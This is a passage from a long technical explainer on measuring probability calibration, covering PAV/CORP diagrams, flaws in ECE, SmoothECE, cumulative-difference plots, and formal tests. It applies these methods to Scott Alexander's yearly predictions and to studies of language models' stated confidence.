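| PAV result | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome at 30% is lower than the one at 20%, so these two cases merge, with a frequency of 1/2. The outcome at 40% is 1, which is higher than 1/2 and needs no change. The outcome at 50% is 0, so it merges with the one at 40%, again with a frequency of 1/2. The 0 at 60% joins this second pair and lowers its frequency to 1/3. That is below the first pair's 1/2, so all five cases merge, with two events in five, or 0.4. The last two outcomes are both 1 and need no change.

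Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the bin's observed frequency. Anyone who runs the algorithm on the same data gets the same diagram. For Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues also plotted the raw forecasts of the European weather centre's model, each of which is the share of its 52 simulations that produced rain. Forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 (17% to 38%) formed one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and forecasts from 21/52 to 42/52 (40% to 81%) formed another, where it rained 48.1% of the time. An 80% forecast from this model was therefore no better a sign of rain than a 40% forecast.

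The same calculation splits the Brier score without any choice of bins. Miscalibration is the amount by which the score improves when the PAV results replace the forecasts. Discrimination, which corresponds to resolution, is the amount by which the PAV results score better than a constant forecast of the base rate. The European model scored 0.266 at Niamey, worse than the constant forecast's 0.244, because its miscalibration of 0.066 exceeded its discrimination of 0.044. A simple statistical forecast scored 0.206, with a miscalibration of 0.017.

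CORP assumes that the true curve never falls, so events are at least as frequent after higher forecasts as after lower ones. This is usually reasonable, and forecasters tend to dismiss a dip in a binned curve as an artifact. But if a model does rank some cases in the wrong order, PAV will flatten the dip into a horizontal step, and the reader will see a lack of discrimination instead of a reversal.

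In simulations with calibrated forecasts, the CORP curve was closer to the truth than every binned alternative at every sample size. In other simulations, binning did slightly better only when the true curve was nearly horizontal and there were very few bins. CORP does not remove sampling noise, so the diagram still needs its consistency band. In the eight-case example, the Brier score falls from 0.226 to 0.15 after PAV, which suggests a miscalibration of 0.076, but eight outcomes are too few to support that conclusion.

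### Smoothing, and the jump in ECE

Binning also has a fault that more data cannot fix, which is that a tiny change in the forecasts can cause a large change in ECE. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster who always says 50% for an event that happens half the time. The ECE is exactly 0, the best possible value. Suppose the forecaster instead says 50.1% when the event is going to happen and 49.9% when it is not. The event then follows every forecast of 50.1% and none of the forecasts of 49.9%, so the exact ECE, computed separately for each forecast value, rises to 0.499.

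In this case, binned ECE depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is even or odd. An even number puts a bin edge at 50%, which separates the two values and gives an ECE near 0.5. With an odd number, both values fall in the middle bin, where their errors cancel and the ECE is near 0. When Chidambaram and colleagues increased the number of bins from 1 to 100, the ECE jumped back and forth.

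Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a weighted average that changes gradually along the axis. With pᵢ for the forecasts and cᵢ for the outcomes, the height of their curve at probability t is

Σ K(t, pᵢ) cᵢ / Σ K(t, pᵢ).

The weight K is a bell curve, so forecasts close to t count most. Near 0 and 1, the part of the bell that would extend past the axis is reflected back inside. The bell's width σ, called the bandwidth, controls the amount of smoothing, as bin width does in a binned diagram. Meteorologists had smoothed reliability curves before, but they chose the bandwidth to estimate the curve well from limited data. Błasiok and Nakkiran show that some smoothing is necessary even with unlimited data, because the exact curve can change abruptly, as in the 50% example.

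Their summary number, SmoothECE, smooths the differences between outcome and forecast and adds up their absolute size:

SmoothECE at bandwidth σ = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, pᵢ)(cᵢ − pᵢ)| dt.

This value never rises as σ grows, so it equals σ at exactly one point. That σ is both the bandwidth to use and the reported error, and a computer finds it by repeatedly halving the search interval. For the nudged forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%, it is about 0.02, and it shrinks to 0 as the nudges do. Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that SmoothECE stays within fixed bounds set by the distance to calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated.

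Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether the jump in ECE matters in practice, using three networks on each of two collections of small images and a wider range of network designs on ImageNet. They compared binned ECE, with between 1 and 100 bins, with SmoothECE and with their own smoothed measure, which adds random noise to a model's raw scores. All three measures gave nearly identical values, and on the small images the choice of bins did not change which network ranked as best calibrated. The researchers suggest that noise in real data and training keeps models away from the artificial cases where ECE jumps, although they describe the test as far from comprehensive.

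This result seems at odds with the doubling that Kumar and colleagues found, but they had already recalibrated their network, so the remaining error was small and both cancellation and noise could change it by a large fraction. If a network is overconfident throughout, its errors have the same sign in every bin and do not cancel, however wide the bins are. Binned ECE is therefore adequate for finding a large error in a large test set, but much less reliable for comparing models that are already close to calibrated, or for a test set of a few hundred cases.

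### Cumulative differences

Tygert proposed a plot that needs neither bins nor a bandwidth. The analyst sorts the cases by forecast, subtracts each forecast from its outcome, and plots the running total divided by n:

Dₖ = (1/n) Σ (cⱼ − pⱼ), summed over the k lowest forecasts.

The horizontal axis is k/n, the share of cases counted so far. If the forecasts are calibrated, the line fluctuates around zero. If events happen more often than forecast over some range, the line climbs there, and its slope is the average error. A steady slope of −0.1 means that the forecasts in that range were ten percentage points too high on average. Only the slope measures the error within a range, because the height at any point also includes errors from earlier cases.

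A triangle at the start of the plot shows how much wandering to expect by chance. Its height is √(Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))/n, the standard deviation of the final total for a calibrated forecaster. Tygert warns that random walks often seem to drift for short stretches, so only long, steep slopes are good evidence of miscalibration. In simulated examples with 1,000 or 10,000 cases, both the cumulative plots and the ordinary diagrams worked well. With 100 cases, the ordinary diagrams became hard to interpret, but the cumulative plot still showed roughly the right error at both ends of the scale and made it clear that there was too little data to judge the middle.

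The plot also yields a summary number that doesn't depend on the choice of bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, use the range of the line, its highest point minus its lowest. For a calibrated forecaster and a large sample, the expected range is about 1.6 times the height of the triangle, and it shrinks to zero as data accumulate. They proved that the binned error of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, by contrast, never falls below a fixed positive value if the bins get narrower while the number of cases in each stays limited.

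For the eight forecasts in the PAV table, the line spans a range of 0.14, from −0.01 to 0.13. The triangle's height is 0.15, so chance alone would produce a range of roughly 0.24. The 0.076 of apparent miscalibration is therefore not evidence of real miscalibration. With the cumulative plot, readers can't simply look up how often the event followed a forecast of 70%. They have to estimate a slope and add it to the forecast, which is probably one reason the ordinary diagram remains standard.

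### Testing for calibration

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* counts 82 measures, and the number keeps growing. Recent statistical work has turned to formal tests of whether a deviation is real. Delong and Wüthrich (2025), in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates*, point out that tests using the CORP diagram's miscalibration score need a fresh simulation to establish how large a score chance could produce. They avoid this by splitting the data. They fit a corrected version of the forecasts on one half, then use the other half to test whether the correction fits new cases much better than the original forecasts do. The threshold for "much better" is the same for every data set, and the false alarm rate stays below the chosen limit at any sample size. The test has reasonable power in medium and large samples when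 the errors are not small, but like CORP it assumes that the forecasts rank the cases correctly.

With enough data, any such test will reject almost every real forecaster, because no one is perfectly calibrated. For large samples, it makes more sense to ask whether the forecasts are close enough for their purpose. LeDuc (2026), in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, builds a test of this kind for prediction intervals, in which the analyst decides in advance how much miscalibration to accept.

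## Grading stated confidence: personal forecasters and language models, 2014 to 2026

A weather office can grade thousands of forecasts, but a person who keeps a list of predictions may have only a hundred a year. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* (formerly *Slate Star Codex*), began grading a yearly list with his predictions for 2014. His 100 predictions for 2020 covered politics, the pandemic and his private life, and included a 50% chance that Donald Trump would be re-elected and an 80% chance that Alexander would post at least ten tweets.

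Alexander uses a few fixed probabilities, mostly multiples of 10%. At the end of the year, he discards predictions that proved unclear and restates every prediction below 50% as its opposite, so a 10% chance that something happens becomes a 90% chance that it does not. The graph then starts at 50%, and each bin holds more predictions.

Flipping can also hide an error. Suppose a forecaster says 80% for events that happen 70% of the time, and 20% for an equal number of events that happen 10% of the time. Both sets of forecasts are ten percentage points too high. Flipping turns the 20% forecasts into 80% forecasts that the events won't happen, which come true 90% of the time. Together, the forecasts in the 80% bin come true 80% of the time, so its point lies on the diagonal.

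### The results for 2020

Alexander published these counts in *2020 Predictions* but gave none for the few predictions at 95%. The last two columns show the average number of correct predictions a perfectly calibrated forecaster would make and the range containing the middle 90% of that forecaster's results. This range is the consistency bar expressed as counts.

| Stated probability | Correct | Observed frequency | Expected correct | Consistency bar |
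|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 | 22% | 4.5 | 2–7 |
| 60% | 8 of 16 | 50% | 9.6 | 6–13 |
| 70% | 15 of 21 | 71% | 14.7 | 11–18 |
| 80% | 14 of 22 | 64% | 17.6 | 14–20 |
| 90% | 16 of 19 | 84% | 17.1 | 15–19 |
| All | 55 of 87 | 63% | 63.5 | 57–70 |

Four of the five points lie below the diagonal, and Alexander concluded that the year's predictions were overconfident. No single bin has enough predictions to establish this. Every point is inside its bar, although the points at 50% and 80% are at the very bottom of theirs.

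The ECE is also inconclusive. The five gaps amount to 2.5, 1.6, 0.3, 3.6 and 1.1 predictions, or 9.1 out of 87, which gives an ECE of about 0.105. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same counts and independent outcomes would have an average ECE of about 0.081, and would exceed 0.105 in roughly one year in five.

The total is more informative because chance errors in different bins tend to cancel, while errors in a consistent direction add up. Its standard deviation is √(Σ nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)), or about 4.0, where fₖ is the stated probability. Alexander had 8.5 fewer correct predictions than expected, a shortfall of 2.1 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large only about 2% of the time.

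*Prediction Calibration* (2017) objects to grading forecasters with reliability diagrams because the method limits them to a few probabilities, needs many predictions at each one, and plots a bin of three predictions the same way as a bin of thirty. The post proposes two cumulative curves instead. Each correct prediction at probability p adds 1/p to one curve, because it takes an average of 1/p predictions at that probability to get one right. Each wrong prediction adds 1/(1 − p) to the other. If the forecaster is well calibrated, both curves estimate the number of predictions made, so they should end close together.

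For Alexander's 78 predictions above 50% in 2020, the curve for correct predictions ends at 70 and the curve for wrong predictions ends at 110, which again indicates overconfidence. But the three misses at 90% account for 30 of those 110, so one more miss at that level would have added ten. The method doesn't need bins, but it is highly sensitive to a few confident mistakes.

### Do predictions at 50% mean anything?

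The nine predictions at 50% account for 2.5 of the 8.5 missing correct answers, and their wording was arbitrary. Alexander could have predicted that Trump would not be re-elected, also at 50%, which would have turned a wrong prediction into a right one. At any other probability the wording makes no difference, because flipping turns both versions into the same entry.

If Alexander had worded all nine predictions the other way, seven would have been right. The measured overconfidence would fall from about 10% to 4%, and the shortfall from 2.1 standard deviations to 0.9. Leaving the nine out gives 8% and 1.6 standard deviations. ECE would stay at 0.105 after the reversal, because 78% is as far from 50% as 22% is. The evidence that Alexander was overconfident in 2020 therefore depends heavily on how he happened to word these nine predictions.

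Readers have argued for years about how to treat 50% predictions. In his review for 2019, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) also carried, Alexander conceded that they "don't mean anything" but kept them for questions that seemed evenly balanced. One solution is to enter every prediction twice, once as worded and once as its negation. This treats predictions consistently, but the point at 50% then always falls on the diagonal, so it gives no information about the forecaster's calibration.

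Another option is to set a rule for wording predictions, such as always naming the outcome that an uninformed person would consider less likely. In a race with ten candidates, a 50% chance that one of them wins is a bold claim. If only 10% of such claims came true, the forecaster would learn that 50% was too high. The rule doesn't help with a coin toss or a close race between two candidates.

Changing a 50% prediction to 51% gives it a direction but helps little in practice, because the one-point gap equals two standard deviations of the observed frequency only after about 10,000 outcomes.

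### Correlated outcomes and strange years

The 2% figure assumes that the outcomes were independent. Alexander attributed most of the misses to expecting a much shorter COVID lockdown and not foreseeing a dispute with the *New York Times*. A long lockdown made several predictions more likely to fail together, including that Alexander would be back at work outside the home (90%) and that regular *Dungeons & Dragons* games would resume (95%).

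Even weak dependence between outcomes matters with this many predictions. If every pair had a correlation of 0.03, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 4.0 to about 7.4, and the shortfall would be only 1.1 standard deviations. Ordinary consistency bars are calculated as if outcomes were independent, so misjudging one pandemic counts as many separate mistakes.

Alexander first rejected this as an excuse, because a calibrated forecaster should allow for unexpected events, but then wondered whether it was one after all. If most years are normal and a few are very strange, a forecaster who cannot tell which is coming should look slightly underconfident in the normal years and very overconfident in the strange ones. Alexander was 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020. At those rates, five normal years would balance two strange ones.

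Combining years is a rough test of this reply. *Prediction Calibration* lists the counts for 2016, and *Grading My 2021 Predictions* lists those for 2021.

| Stated probability | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 49% |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 53% |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 76% |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 77% |
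| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 89% |

The combined ECE is about 0.04, and a calibrated forecaster would score about 0.05 by chance alone. These 265 predictions therefore provide no evidence of miscalibration, which fits Alexander's reply. But if the outcomes within a year are linked, the data are closer to three independent observations than to 265. A forecaster could also use the same reply to excuse any bad year, unless they had said in advance how often to expect strange years.

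### Questions the forecaster chose

A forecaster who picks the questions can produce a perfect diagram without any skill. Someone could give a 75% chance of not winning the lottery on each of three days, and a 75% chance of winning it on a fourth. Three of the four predictions come true, so the point lies on the diagonal. The trick does show up in the Brier score, which is 0.19, whereas honest probabilities would have scored almost 0.

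Alexander doesn't appear to have any interest in cheating, but the choice of questions still affects the results. Some predictions are also about Alexander's own conduct, such as publishing a particular essay or finishing the annual review by a certain date. Unlike a weather forecaster, Alexander could therefore improve the score by influencing the outcome.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes alternative probabilities for many of Alexander's questions, argues that calibration is only a small part of predicting well. He prefers to examine the reasoning behind each forecast, because self-chosen questions vary in difficulty. For 2021, Alexander gave Andrew Yang an 80% chance of becoming mayor of New York. Mowshowitz thought in hindsight that even 60% would have been generous, since Yang was unproven and faced many rivals with a lot of time left. That year, 87% of the forecasts in Alexander's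 80% bin came true, so a reader could not tell from the diagram that one of them might have been poor.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids part of this problem. In one such comparison for 2021, Mowshowitz scored better than Alexander, and prediction markets scored better than both. Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's probabilities first, so the comparison between the two was not entirely fair.

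### Asking language models for a number

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of fixed questions, which removes the shortage of data, but the choice of questions still has a large effect on the results. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study, with the analysis plan filed in advance. The models answered questions from six sets and stated a probability that each answer was right. They averaged 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

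That average conceals differences in both directions. These are four of the models on 86 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and 173 reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test:

| Model | Logic: correct | Logic: confidence | Reading: correct | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
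| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o's confidence was higher on the puzzles, which it mostly got wrong, than on the reading questions, which it mostly got right. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. A model whose confidence was always 80% would look overconfident on a test where it scored 50% and underconfident on one where it scored 95%.

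The researchers kept only the 86 of the logic set's 230 questions for which every model gave a usable response, so those 86 may not be typical. They created LifeEval to vary difficulty in a more controlled way. It asks a model to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age will die, and to state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability, so individual outcomes add no sampling noise.

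The models averaged 34% confidence for the one-year range, when the true chance was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, when it was 92%. The five models designed to reason at length before answering had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3 gave nearly the same confidence however hard the question was.

Some models may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040, so memorization can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

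ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested somewhat newer systems. They wrote 200 private questions with four options each, divided equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling particular words from well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid. Fifteen models or settings answered every question three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question.

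| | Correct | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Newer versions were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.227, far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Claude Opus improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6.

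The top three scores are too close to rank. Repeating the same 200 questions shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how well it would do on other questions. The volunteer has the lowest ECE, but noise alone could give a perfectly calibrated respondent with a Brier score near 0.10 an ECE of about 0.05, if the answers were spread evenly over ten bins.

The paper uses the Brier score as its main measure of calibration, although the score also depends on how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie on the Brier score, but their smoothed diagrams differ, with a SmoothECE of 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini.

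### Crowded bins and missing points

Language models, like people, tend to give round numbers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the LifeEval confidences from the non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from the reasoning models. Many stated values therefore fall exactly on the edge of a bin. The paper's ECE formula and its plots treat these edges differently, so an answer at 0.90 falls in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 in one and the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 in the other. The researchers put answers at exactly 1.0 in a separate bin to distinguish claims of certainty from answers at 0.95.

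When stated confidences cluster, most of the diagram can be empty. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all of its answers on ConfidenceBench, so any curve between those clusters rests on very few answers. Its smoothed curve was almost flat, a sign of very low resolution.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) omits bins with fewer than ten answers from its diagrams. This removes erratic points and barely affects ECE, but without a histogram, readers can't tell whether a model rarely or never expresses doubt.

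The same study shows how extreme crowding affects ECE. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence in several ways and tested it on math problems. They reported both ECE and AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

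| Training method | Correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 |
| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 |

The two methods had almost the same ECE, but CoCA-lite's confidence was close to constant. A model that always stated 82.8% would get a Brier score of 0.142, almost the same as CoCA-lite's. Chidambaram and Ge produced this effect on purpose by replacing every confidence with the average accuracy, but here it resulted from training. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the CoCA-lite model was right only 4.9% of the time, and its ECE rose to 0.756. CALIBER's ECE rose to 0.399, so its confidence also didn't fall enough to reflect how hard the new questions were.

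### How the researcher asks

Before reasoning, a language model can only estimate how often it would solve such a problem, but after answering it can judge the particular answer it produced. Finlay and colleagues trained their models to state their confidence at both points. On unfamiliar questions, their 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was correct and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when the answer was wrong. A reliability diagram of the model's confidence before reasoning can therefore differ from one of its confidence afterward, even for the same answers.

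Other methods do not ask the model for a number at all. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another and compared four sources of confidence. These are the averages for the five largest models, which include Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B:

| Source of confidence | Squared calibration error | AUROC |
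|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five prompts | 0.016 | 0.772 |
| Agreement among models | 0.024 | 0.704 |
| Stated by the model | 0.205 | 0.448 |
| Model's internal probability of "yes" or "no" | 0.217 | 0.582 |

The calibration error here averages squared gaps, so 0.205 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.45 and is not comparable with an ordinary ECE. The stated confidences were slightly worse than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Agreement among the five prompts looks much better, but with only six sets of questions the differences were not statistically significant. The majority answer can have the support of three, four or five prompts, so the diagram for agreement has just three points.

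Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question from a single model, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments with models from families such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always close to the diagonal when they answered directly. Versions trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident.

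The researchers' explanation is that predicting text rewards calibration. If a model gives 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it can improve its predictions by lowering that probability. Some later training methods reward preferred answers instead, so they don't reward calibration in the same way. In a comparison of three related Mistral 7B models, the base model and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than one trained on preferences between answers.

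Base models that reasoned step by step through grade-school math problems were instead underconfident. Suppose 30 of the 50 samples for a problem reach the correct answer and the other 20 give different wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but the confidence is only 60%. If that happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and the point lies far above the diagonal.
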